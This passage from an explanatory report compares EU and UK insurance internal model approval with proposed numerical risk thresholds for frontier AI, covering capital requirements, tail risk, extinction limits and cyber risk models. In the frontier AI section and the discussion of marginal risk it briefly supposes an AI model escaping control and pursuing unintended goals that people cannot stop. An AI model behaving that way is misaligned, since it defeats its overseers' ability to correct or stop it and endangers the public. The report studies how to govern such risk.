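# Insurance internal model approval as a template for numerical risk thresholds in frontier AI

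## What insurers' internal models and AI risk thresholds are

Insurers in the European Union and the United Kingdom must hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. Under a procedure called internal model approval, an insurer may calculate this amount with its own model of rare, severe losses, but only after a public authority, the supervisor, has examined and approved the model. The procedure is relevant to AI because some researchers want the companies that train the most capable AI models to keep the probability of a catastrophe below a stated number. The company would know the most about that probability, but would also have the most to gain from a low estimate. Insurance supervisors have dealt with firms in that position for about a decade.

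### Capital, own funds and the SCR

An insurer collects premiums first and pays claims later, sometimes decades later. It sets money aside for the claims it expects, and those provisions count among its liabilities. If a storm season or a market crash costs more than expected, the difference comes out of own funds, which are the insurer's assets minus its liabilities, with some adjustments. For example, own funds include debt that the insurer repays only after its other obligations, but exclude shares that it holds in itself. If own funds run out, policyholders may go unpaid.

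The solvency capital requirement (SCR) is the amount of own funds that an insurer must hold. The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) sets it at the 99.5% value at risk over one year, which is the loss that the insurer has a 0.5% (1-in-200) probability of exceeding in the next twelve months. If L is the fall in own funds over the year, the SCR is the smallest amount x for which P(L > x) ≤ 0.005.

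For example, an insurer with assets of €1,000 million and liabilities of €800 million has own funds of €200 million. If its one-in-200 loss is €150 million, it meets the requirement with €50 million to spare.

An insurer whose capital falls below its SCR must tell the supervisor immediately, submit a recovery plan within two months and normally meet the SCR again within six. If its capital falls below a lower threshold, the Minimum Capital Requirement, it can lose its licence. Most firms hold well above both amounts. Chaplin's *The Standard Formula*, a guide from the law firm Skadden, gives usual targets of 130% to 150% of the SCR, with listed companies typically above 180%, and concludes that the SCR has in effect become the minimum.

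### The standard formula and the internal model

An insurer without an approved model uses the standard formula, a rule-book calculation with the same design for everyone. It has modules for life, non-life and health underwriting risk (roughly, the risk that policies of each kind cost more than the insurer expected), for market risk and for the default of counterparties. The insurer calculates each module at the 99.5% level and then combines them with fixed correlations, because the worst year for storms need not be the worst year for shares:

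Basic SCR = √( Σ Corr(i,j) × SCR(i) × SCR(j) )

The sum runs over every pair of modules, including each module with itself. For illustration, two modules of €100 million and €60 million with a correlation of 0.25 give a total of about €129 million instead of €160 million. The insurer then adds a charge for operational risk and adjusts for losses that lower taxes or smaller bonuses to policyholders would absorb.

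The formula suits most insurers but not all. An internal model is an insurer's own replacement for all or part of the formula. A firm might model only its underwriting risk, for example, and use the formula for everything else. The core of the model is a probability distribution forecast, which assigns probabilities to a full set of possible future events and to the resulting changes in own funds. A computer typically simulates a very large number of possible years. If it simulates 100,000 (again an illustrative figure), the SCR is roughly the loss in the 500th worst year.

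Chaplin estimates that developing a model costs tens of millions even for a mid-sized company and hundreds of millions for a large one, and applications run to thousands of pages. In return, the insurer gets a capital requirement that fits its business better and, it hopes, is lower. According to Chaplin, that reduction has sometimes failed to appear, because supervisors tend to use the approval process to press for more cautious assumptions where they have concerns.

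### Solvency II and Solvency UK

The 2009 directive and the rules around it are called Solvency II. The regime has applied since 1 January 2016, when it replaced 14 older directives, and supervisors decided the first internal model applications in 2015. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015) sets out the detailed tests that a model has to pass.

Britain kept the regime when it left the EU and later rewrote it. On 31 December 2024 the government revoked the inherited EU law. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, replaced it with its own rules, completing the work in *PS15/24* (2024). Lawyers and officials call the result Solvency UK. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Ten things you need to know about Solvency UK* traces where the old provisions went, mostly into the PRA's rulebook. The British version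 has fewer and broader tests for internal models. Under *SoP3/24* (2024), the PRA can also permit a model with known limitations if it attaches safeguards.

The EU has also reviewed its own version, with little effect on internal models. Directive (EU) 2025/2 changed two of the articles on a single insurer's internal model. Article 112(7) previously allowed a supervisor, if it stated its reasons, to ask an insurer with an approved model to estimate what the standard formula would give. Every such insurer must now supply that estimate every two years. A new paragraph in Article 122 concerns the volatility adjustment, a correction to the interest rates insurers use to value their liabilities. Member states may let insurers model how this correction moves with bond markets, subject to a floor on the resulting SCR.

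Both changes apply from 30 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025). The main amendments it lists concern valuation, reporting and the standard formula, and do not change the internal model tests.

### Who sets the figure

In the insurance template, lawmakers set the level of protection, and the insurer calculates how much capital that level requires. The supervisor decides whether the insurer's model meets established standards but does not set the capital figure itself.

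Under Article 112 of the directive, the supervisor may approve a model only if it is satisfied that the insurer's systems for managing risk are adequate and that the model meets standards for its use in the business, statistical quality, calibration, the explanation of past profits and losses, validation and documentation. The insurer has to prove this by submitting evidence, and it must be able to justify its assumptions. The insurer's board has to approve the application. No rule prescribes a method, so two insurers can use quite different methods and both win approval.

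Supervisors can still change the figure. They can impose a capital add-on, which is extra capital for a firm whose model or governance falls short, though the European Union intended this as a last resort. They can send an insurer back to the standard formula if its model stops meeting the standards and the insurer fails to carry out its repair plan. They can also apply the informal pressure that Chaplin describes, which makes the line between judging a calculation and making one less clear in practice than in the statute.

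Internal model approval is presumably attractive for AI because a public authority could rule on a developer's risk estimate without first producing a better one. The authority would still need staff who can find faults in an estimate and agreed standards for judging it.

### Frontier AI and its thresholds

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The harms at issue are catastrophic. An AI model might help attackers disable power grids or other critical systems, or help someone build a biological weapon. Its developer might also lose control of it, so that it pursues goals nobody intended and people cannot stop it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites expert warnings that range from cyberattacks to human extinction.

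A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a stated harm, or on expected harm, in a stated period. Campos and colleagues, who call it a risk tolerance, give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of being able to provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Forum reported that developers used capability thresholds more than any other kind. It considered risk thresholds more direct but hard to apply while nobody could estimate the risks reliably.

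A capability threshold is a proxy for a probability of harm, and whether it is set at the right level depends on a risk model, a calculation of how likely and how large the harm is. Campos and colleagues explain that for a given risk tolerance and level of capability, there is a minimum strength of safeguards that keeps the risk within the tolerance. Any two of these quantities determine the third. In early 2025 they found no developer that had explicitly set its risk tolerance in this way, which means that developers were choosing capability levels and safeguards without stating how much risk they accepted.

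An insurer's capital requirement and an AI risk threshold need opposite outputs from a risk model (this comparison, too, is an inference). Insurance law sets the probability at 0.5% and the insurer's model estimates the size of the loss, whereas a risk threshold sets the harm and the developer's model estimates its probability. Both estimates depend on the far end of a distribution of losses, so a supervisor would be examining similar work. If the estimate is too high, an insurer can raise more money or take on less risk. A developer can only reduce the risk, through stronger safeguards or a less capable model, because financial reserves can't undo a harm such as a pandemic.

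### The case for borrowing

The general argument for borrowing from other industries is that those whose failures can kill people have spent decades learning to manage risk, while AI developers have mostly started afresh. Campos and colleagues, who take nuclear power and aviation as their examples to follow, found that developers' safety frameworks generally neither built on the risk management literature nor referred to it. The frameworks lacked a defined risk tolerance, a quantitative assessment of risk and a systematic search for risks. The missing tolerance concerned them most, because without one the risk can keep rising while safeguards become less adequate.

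More than a year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still described the application of these methods to frontier AI as comparatively limited. It notes that most standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models. The proposals it reviews draw on nuclear power, aviation and healthcare.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, argues against borrowing techniques from nuclear power because nuclear technology changes too slowly. It describes AI risk as fast-moving, often adversarial, varied in form and harmful to society at large. The commentary matches each trait with a field that has experience with it: finance for speed, cybersecurity for adversaries, enterprise risk management for breadth, and environmental assessment for harm to outsiders.

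Insurance fits some items on that list better than others. Insurers handle many kinds of risk and revise their models as the business changes. However, few of their catastrophes are caused by an intelligent adversary, and the first losses fall on the insurer's own funds, whereas those from an AI catastrophe would fall mainly on third parties. The Frontier Model Forum raises a further difficulty that applies to a comparison with any industry. Aviation regulators could set numerical limits because they had empirical data and understood how aircraft fail, but frontier AI has no comparable record.

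Very little has been published on the specific comparison with internal model approval. AI Frontiers draws on finance to recommend that each risk have a named owner and that the owners meet as a committee. This is sensible, but very different from having a supervisor judge a calculation. Campos and colleagues come closest, proposing a numerical limit, ideally set by regulators, and risk models built from scenarios and structured surveys of experts. Their proposal gives the AI side of items 1 to 3 below some published basis. Most of the rest is inference from the insurance rules.

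### The approval procedure, task by task

1. Choosing the number. Lawmakers fix the level of protection for every insurer. AI counterpart: a limit on the probability of a stated harm in a stated period.
2. Building the model. The insurer forecasts a probability distribution that covers all its material risks. AI counterpart: scenarios that lead from an AI model's abilities to harm, with a probability for each step.
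3. Recording expert judgement. The insurer justifies each assumption in writing, explains why it rejected the alternatives and identifies the circumstances in which the assumption would be false. AI counterpart: a written record of experts' estimates and their reasons.
4. Validation. People independent of the model's builders test it regularly, including against experience. AI counterpart: independent tests of a risk estimate, with few or no catastrophes to compare it with.
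5. The use test. The insurer demonstrates that the model plays an important role in its own decisions. AI counterpart: an estimate that governs whether to train, release or restrict an AI model.
6. Supervisory challenge. The supervisor questions the assumptions and may require the insurer to run its model on benchmark portfolios. AI counterpart: an authority with test cases and rough estimates of its own.
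7. The decision. The supervisor approves or refuses within six months of a complete application, and gives reasons for a refusal. AI counterpart: permission to rely on the developer's estimate, with a fallback rule for developers that lack permission.
8. Monitoring and change. The insurer keeps its model up to date and needs fresh approval for major changes. AI counterpart: a new estimate whenever the AI model, its safeguards or its uses change materially.

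## Choosing the number: harm, probability and time period

A numerical limit on risk must specify a harm, a probability and a time period. For insurers, lawmakers have set the probability at 0.5% and the period at one year. For frontier AI, researchers have proposed probabilities ranging from 10% a year, in an example about critical infrastructure, to one in 100 million a year for human extinction.

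### What the 99.5% level leaves out

In a simulation of 100,000 years, the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) is roughly the 500th-largest loss. Any of the 499 larger losses could grow tenfold without changing the SCR.

Two insurers with the same 500th-largest loss can have very different losses in their worst years. For example, two invented insurers, A and B, each have own funds of €200 million and a 500th-largest loss of €150 million. Insurer A loses between €150 million and €190 million in each of its 500 worst years. Insurer B's losses are in the same range in 400 of its 500 worst years, but it also sells earthquake cover, and in the other 100 years an earthquake costs it €2,000 million.

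| Illustrative figures | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| SCR (99.5% value at risk) | €150 million | €150 million |
| Average loss in the 500 worst years | €165 million | €532 million |
| Largest loss | €190 million | €2,000 million |
| Simulated years in which own funds run out | 0 | 100 |

Both insurers meet the requirement with the same margin, but B has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of failing with €1,800 million missing. Actuaries call the average in the second row the expected shortfall, or tail value at risk. A capital rule based on this measure would require more than three times as much capital from B as from A.

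Judging from the definitions, an AI limit can have the same gap. If the limit covers any event that kills at least 1,000 people, then 1,001 deaths and human extinction both count as one event. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that regulators of other industries often avoid this by setting limits for several sizes of accident. The Dutch nuclear rule it describes permits a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident with 10 deaths. The permitted probability falls a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths, so for 1,000 deaths it is one in a billion a year.

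But this rule is too steep to extend to extinction. Extrapolated to eight billion deaths, it would permit an annual probability of less than 2 in 10²³, and nobody could ever verify a probability that low.

### One curve, read in two directions

Insurers and AI developers need opposite outputs from the same curve, G(x), which gives the probability that the year's loss exceeds x. An insurer finds the loss x for which G(x) = 0.005. A developer calculates G(h) for a stated harm h and checks that it is no higher than the permitted probability.

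Someone who knew the whole curve relating harm to probability could do both calculations equally well, but nobody does. The AI calculation is likely to be harder, though the reasons that follow are inferences. An insurer needs the curve only as far as a probability of one in 200, while an AI developer has to estimate the curve as far as the stated harm, whose probability may be one in a million.

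Errors are also harder to allow for when the limit is a very small probability. If an insurer underestimates its one-in-200 loss by 20%, the capital insurers usually hold above the SCR will probably cover the mistake. An estimate of a very small probability can easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so it would have to be ten or a hundred times below the limit to leave room for such an error.

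The two results also lead to different decisions. An insurer whose SCR rises from €149 million to €151 million has to find a little more money, while a developer whose risk estimate crosses the limit may have to withhold a product.

Other industries soften this cliff edge by using two limits. Risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce, and risk below the lower one needs no further action. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues report that the British nuclear regulator sets the limits for a member of the public's risk of death at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year.

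ALARP and risk thresholds are both risk acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Other criteria require the best available technology or the consent of the people at risk.

### For and against risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argue for risk thresholds mainly because these thresholds concern the harm itself. A capability threshold might restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless. Capability thresholds for hacking and biology might also tolerate very different amounts of risk without anyone noticing. Risk thresholds can express both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps a company spend its safety budget where it does the most good. They also let the company choose its safeguards, which is useful when the best ones may not exist yet.

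Another argument for setting the number in advance is that a company that sees its risk estimate first has a strong incentive to convince itself that the estimate is acceptable. However, as the paper acknowledges, a number set in advance also gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low estimate.

The main objection, which the Frontier Model Forum shares, is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Incident data is lacking, and researchers poorly understand how AI systems work and why they fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on potential attackers. General-purpose AI also has so many uses that a regulator must decide which consequences a developer is responsible for. Setting the limit requires judgements about the value of a life or of future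 generations, on which people disagree. The paper replies that companies already make these judgements whenever they release a model, without stating them.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They argue that until risk estimates improve, a risk threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. Internal model approval gives an estimate much more weight, since an approved model's output becomes the insurer's legal capital requirement. An AI version would go further than Koessler and colleagues thought justified in 2024, and the case for it depends on whether estimates have become reliable enough since.

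A supervisor could start with the weaker consequences the paper suggests. For example, a company whose estimate is above the limit might have to run further tests, or notify its board or the regulator, who could then veto the release.

### What the limit has to state

Campos and colleagues prefer to express a risk tolerance as probability times severity per unit of time. When severity is hard to quantify, they would instead describe a harmful scenario in words and limit its probability, as in their infrastructure example.

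The two forms can lead to different decisions about the same risk. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a million deaths both give 10 expected deaths, so a limit on the product treats them alike. The Dutch rule would be far stricter about the second. A probability limit means little until someone specifies the harm. A 1-in-10,000 chance per year amounts to 0.1 expected deaths a year if the event kills 1,000 people, and about 800,000 if it kills everyone.

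A risk limit can reasonably be higher if it covers more scenarios. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, which is about the same total. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI limit might cover only direct effects. Such a limit would include an attack by someone using the model but exclude harm to workers displaced by AI.

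Aviation sets its risk limits per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year. A twelve-month period would suit an AI company's business cycle, but Koessler and colleagues point out that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, so the harm could occur after the period ends.

Insurance suggests a way round this, though that is again an inference. An insurer's own funds already reflect the claims it expects in later years, so bad news about those claims counts as a loss now. Similarly, an AI limit could assign all the harm expected from a release to the year of the release.

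Criminals attacked computer networks before AI existed, so a limit on cyber risk has to separate AI's contribution from the rest. Researchers call the increase over a chosen baseline the marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend using marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, rather than for new harms, such as an AI system escaping control. The increase should be measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

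The right baseline is less clear. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves, total risk can rise even when every release meets the threshold. For example, if a rule let each new model add up to 1 in 10,000 a year to the risk from the best existing model, 30 releases could raise the total by 3 in 1,000 a year without any developer breaking the rule.

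A fixed date prevents this. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons, for example, measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. But the world of 2021 becomes harder to reconstruct every year.

### Russell's limit for extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and author of a leading AI textbook, said in testimony reported by PC Gamer that the extinction risk people would accept is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". The columnist Tanit Koch explains this figure by comparing it with the risk from asteroids, which is about the same size and which people live with. Koch adds that people tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year because nuclear power has obvious benefits and engineers can quantify its safeguards. Russell wants developers to prove before release that the risk of losing control is below a defined limit.

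The asteroid comparison is weak support. Nobody chose to be at risk from asteroids, so the fact that people live with that risk is little evidence of what they would accept from a company.

A better argument starts from ordinary safety rules, though Russell does not appear to make it. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year, according to Koessler and colleagues. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. That limit would therefore already cap the probability of extinction at one in a million a year. Russell's figure is a hundred times stricter, which seems a modest tightening given that everyone would die at once.

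Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, Russell's limit allows about 80 expected deaths a year.

Some people inside AI companies put the actual risk far above Russell's limit. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that an Anthropic safety researcher gave a chance of over 10% that AI kills all humans within ten years. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or a million times the limit. In *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, Wilkins (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke of "maybe 20 percent" within one year. Christiano's figure also covers enslavement and collateral damage, so the two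 estimates are not directly comparable.

These are personal judgements, and they may be far too high. But a developer could meet the limit only if they were too high by a factor of about a million, and it would still need evidence for a probability of one in 100 million, which no current or foreseeable method could provide. Russell's number is defensible as a statement of what the public is owed, but it would at present amount to a ban if a supervisor used it to test risk estimates.

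### Numbers for cyberattacks, biology and AI research

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, look for minimum limits that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could all adopt. For cyberattacks, they start from expected harm. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the damage per success for each type of attack, then sum the results. AI's contribution is the total with AI minus the total without it.

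They compare the estimated harm with a reference of $1 billion a year. The figure comes from SB-53, a Californian law on frontier AI, which applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total, so they treat it only as an order of magnitude. Their central estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of April 2026, is $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use it. To bring the harm down to $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what it would be with open access.

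The paper calls its inputs illustrative priors, and its estimate leaves out AI's benefits to defenders. The same calculation also gives about $50 billion a year for a model that can't carry out a full network intrusion, mostly from phishing, fraud and simple malware. A limit of $1 billion would therefore rule out public access to much weaker models too, so it would hardly help a supervisor tell a dangerous new model from its predecessors.

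Anterola and colleagues propose a limit that does not depend on the dollar figures. Its lowest level requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

The proposal requires the lower confidence bound on the success rate to exceed zero, so that a single lucky run can't decide the result. But the bound it uses (Clopper–Pearson) exceeds zero whenever there is at least one success, so one lucky run would still be enough. A supervisor would need to require that the bound exceed some stated positive rate.

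For AI that speeds up AI research, the proposed limit is progress at five times the historical trend for at least three months, which Anterola and colleagues derived from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own thresholds. Anthropic's threshold refers to doubled progress over a year, which adds twelve months of progress beyond the trend. OpenAI's refers to fivefold progress for "several months", which adds the same amount if "several" means three.

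They then tested the limit on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points on a capability index in 134 days, or about 44 points a year, against an earlier trend of about 16 a year. That is 2.7 times the trend, which is below the limit. A supervisor could check compliance with this rule without a risk model. However, the rule specifies no harm or probability, and it is based on what three companies had already accepted, so it doesn't show how much risk it allows.

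The paper gives no number for biological weapons. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that all three inputs (attempts, success rate and casualties) are hypothetical. No existing test covers the whole path from idea to release while also being hard enough for current models and validated across companies. According to the paper, setting a limit would require expert estimates, with stated uncertainty, of how much AI helps at the stages where physical obstacles and the need for hands-on skill still stop attackers. Until those estimates exist, a supervisor who adopted the paper's results would have a figure for cybercrime but not for an engineered pandemic.

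### Justifying the number

Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their risk limits from other industries or countries. Copying works tolerably for individual risk, where many regulators use a limit of one in a million a year. But for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the limits they report range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, so a developer and its critics could both find a respectable precedent. Campos and colleagues would require a developer to justify in writing any significant departure from other industries' norms, but this is a weak constraint when the precedents differ so widely.

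Regulators have also looked at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) applies the same idea to AI, arguing that almost nobody would board a plane if the manufacturer's head of safety put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. The comparison is good evidence that 10% is too high, but it doesn't show what would be low enough. Driving also differs from AI risk because drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves, which is not true of most people an AI catastrophe would harm.

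Cost-benefit analysis addresses the question more directly, since larger benefits can justify a higher limit. Few regulators have tried it systematically, but maritime regulators calculated how much benefit aviation delivers per death, measured by company revenue, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need this approach because no other industry offers comparable benefits, but they note that revenue would miss much of the value of scientific advances. Ziosi and colleagues are more sceptical, since the method works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that are hard to quantify. For extinction, the result would depend almost entirely on the value the analyst assigned to humanity's future, which no market or survey can establish.

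Another possible basis for the number is consent. Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* that Russell told AFP governments are failing in their duty if they let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Literal consent would require asking eight billion people. Regulators use substitutes, such as public consultations, and Ziosi and colleagues mention panels of affected groups. A national legislature can also consent on its citizens' behalf, but not on behalf of foreigners who face the same risk.

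None of these methods produces a unique number, so it matters who chooses it. Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators, who have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, but accept limits set by companies as the second-best option. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level for each type of consequence.

The insurance precedent supports the same division of labour. Lawmakers chose one level of safety for every insurer, and an insurer can't reopen that choice when it argues about its model. For AI, a legislature could approve the number after a public consultation, ideally before any developer has submitted an estimate.

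### Why one in 200 does not transfer

The insurers' level of protection, a one in 200 chance of a breach in a single year, may be less suitable to borrow than their procedure because the risk accumulates over time. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 20 years is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, and over a century it is 39%.

These odds are tolerable in insurance because a breach usually does serious harm only to the insurer's shareholders. The firm's own funds absorb the loss first, and most firms hold more than the required minimum. If one insurer fails, others can still sell cover, and its supervisor can study what went wrong.

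The SCR also does not cap the probability of a bad year. An insurer may double its exposure to hurricanes if it holds the capital to match. A level as loose as one in 200 is reasonable because insurers can hold capital against losses instead of preventing them.

No such alternative exists for an irreversible harm, and after human extinction there would be nobody left to compensate. There would also be no second chance to correct the model. Koessler and colleagues draw from other industries the general principle that the margin of safety should grow with the size and irreversibility of the harm.

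The objection rules out the number but not the procedure. A supervisor can examine an estimate of one in a million in the same way as an estimate of one in 200, though with less confidence. The objection is also weaker where money can repair most of the damage. For ordinary cybercrime, a developer could conceivably hold capital or buy insurance against the additional losses its model causes, and a rule close to the insurers' own might then work.

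Because irreversible risks accumulate, it may be better to set a limit for a long period first and derive the annual limit from it. For example, keeping the chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 over 50 years requires an annual limit of about 1 in 50,000.

### Sharing a limit among developers

Insurance law applies its 0.5% to each firm and sets no limit for the industry. If 400 independent insurers all held exactly the minimum, about two a year would suffer losses larger than their capital. For a catastrophe that would affect everyone, the total is what counts, so somebody has to divide it. (This problem and the figures below are illustrative.)

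Suppose a government limits the risk of a stated catastrophe to 1 in 10,000 a year and five developers could cause it. With equal shares, each may contribute 1 in 50,000. If the supervisor let each of them use the full 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1 in 2,000. Adding the shares is cautious because the chance that at least one developer causes the catastrophe can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, whether or not their failures are linked.

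Equal shares shrink whenever another developer enters the market. When a sixth arrives, each share falls to 1 in 60,000, and a developer with an approved estimate of 1 in 55,000 is over its limit without having changed anything. The supervisor could reserve part of the total for newcomers, but everyone would then face stricter limits from the start.

Developers that the supervisor cannot regulate also use up part of the total. If one of the five is abroad and contributes 1 in 20,000, that takes half of the total and leaves the other four with 1 in 80,000 each.

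The hardest case is when the models are interchangeable. Suppose the annual risk of a biological attack is 1 in 10,000 without AI and 3 in 10,000 with all five models available, and any one of them would give an attacker the same help. Removing a single model leaves the risk at 3 in 10,000. Each developer can then truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although together they have tripled the risk. Koessler and colleagues warn of a related effect, in which each company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

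To prevent this, the supervisor would have to measure risk against a world without any of the five models and then divide the increase among the developers by a fixed rule. No developer could do that calculation alone, because it depends on what the other four models can do and how well their safeguards work.

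## Building a risk model from scenarios to probabilities

A developer that must meet a numerical risk limit needs a risk estimate to compare with it. EU law specifies in some detail what an insurer's calculation of such an estimate must contain. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate AI risk, mostly for cyberattacks, but each meets only some of the insurance requirements.

### What Solvency II requires of the calculation

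The events in an insurer's probability distribution forecast must be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, so that the probabilities add up to one and no loss counts twice. Under the European Commission's 2015 regulation, the insurer may assign probabilities to profit and loss instead of own funds, if it can derive the change in own funds from profit and loss.

Article 229 requires the results of the insurer's techniques to change when its risks change, but stay stable when the input data change for unrelated reasons. The results must contain no material error, and where possible the insurer must adjust the forecast for errors in the model and its estimates.

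The data must be accurate, complete and appropriate. To be complete, the data must cover every relevant parameter and go back far enough to reveal trends. The model must also rank all the material risks it covers, consistently across the firm and over time.

At least once a quarter, the insurer checks whether the model still covers all material quantifiable risks within its scope. One warning sign is a profit or loss that the modelled risks can't explain. Another is a risk that the firm manages through a dedicated process but has left out of the model.

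Article 234 governs how much an insurer may lower its total because its risks rarely all occur at once. The insurer must identify the variables that link its risks, justify its assumptions about them with empirical evidence, and allow for links that grow stronger in extreme conditions. For example, shares and corporate bonds may move fairly independently in ordinary years but fall together in a crisis.

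An insurer may also assume in its model that it would act to limit its losses, such as by cutting bonuses to policyholders after a market crash. Article 236 allows this only if the actions are realistic. The insurer must compare them with what it did in the past and allow for their cost and the time they take. Its board must approve a plan that identifies when the insurer might be unable to act.

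### Six steps from a scenario to expected harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) divides risk modelling into two tasks: writing out plausible paths to harm, and estimating how likely and severe each step is. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes two approaches on which the field has built. One is a scenario method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out in six steps:

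1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The researchers' example categories give 560 combinations, from which they keep a small set that is realistic, mostly common already and likely to get worse with AI.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The probability of success breaks down further into steps, such as entering a network and encrypting its files.
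3. Estimate every part for a world without AI, from incident records and other statistics that an expert then reviews.
4. Choose an indicator of AI ability for each part, usually a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each part would change if attackers had an AI model that could do tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts give a range as well as a best guess.
6. Combine the ranges by simulation. A computer draws a value for every part, calculates the resulting harm and repeats this many times.

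Most calculations of an attack's probability of success use two formulas. If the attacker needs every step to succeed, the probability is the product of the steps' probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If any one of several routes is enough and the attacker can try them all, the probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The following example uses illustrative figures to show the full calculation. Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 200 in total, and each success causes $5 million of damage. Without AI, 2% of attempts succeed, so the expected harm is 200 × 0.02 × $5 million = $20 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $30 million a year, so AI adds $10 million a year.

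### The same average from one rare event

AI could also raise the expected annual cost by $10 million without changing the ordinary attacks, if it added an event that costs $1 billion and happens once every 100 years on average. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the 200 attempts succeed or fail independently.

| Illustrative figures | Expected annual loss | One-in-200 loss | Chance of losing over $100 million in a year |
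|---|---|---|---|
| No AI: 2% of attempts succeed | $20 million | $50 million | Under 0.001% |
| AI raises success to 3% | $30 million | $65 million | Under 0.001% |
| AI adds a 1% annual chance of a $1 billion event | $30 million | $1,020 million | 1% |

A limit on expected harm can't distinguish the last two rows. But if the limit were a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an event costing $500 million, the last row would exceed it tenfold. It would take a long time to learn from experience which row is correct, because even if the last row were correct, the chance of seeing no such event in ten years would be about 90%.

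Each draw in the six-step method's simulation gives a possible value for the average annual loss. The spread of the draws therefore shows how unsure the experts are about that average, not how much losses vary from year to year. If the experts knew every input in the last row exactly, every draw would be $30 million, and the results would not show that the $1 billion event was possible.

An insurer that submitted such a result would not have a probability distribution forecast, and an AI developer could not use the result to calculate the probability of a stated harm (this comparison and those that follow are inferences). Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when rare, very large losses matter, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. They also mention a remedy they left out for simplicity, a two-level simulation that first draws the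 uncertain inputs and then simulates many years with each draw. A supervisor should probably require this simulation, since it would bring the output much closer to what insurers have to produce.

### Results from nine cyber risk models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It divides each attack into at most 14 kinds of step from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. It measures AI ability with two benchmarks, Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

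The AI models of October 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. In some scenarios AI mainly made attacks more numerous, and in others it made them more successful or more damaging. The calculation predates Mythos Preview by about six months, so its "state of the art" is well out of date.

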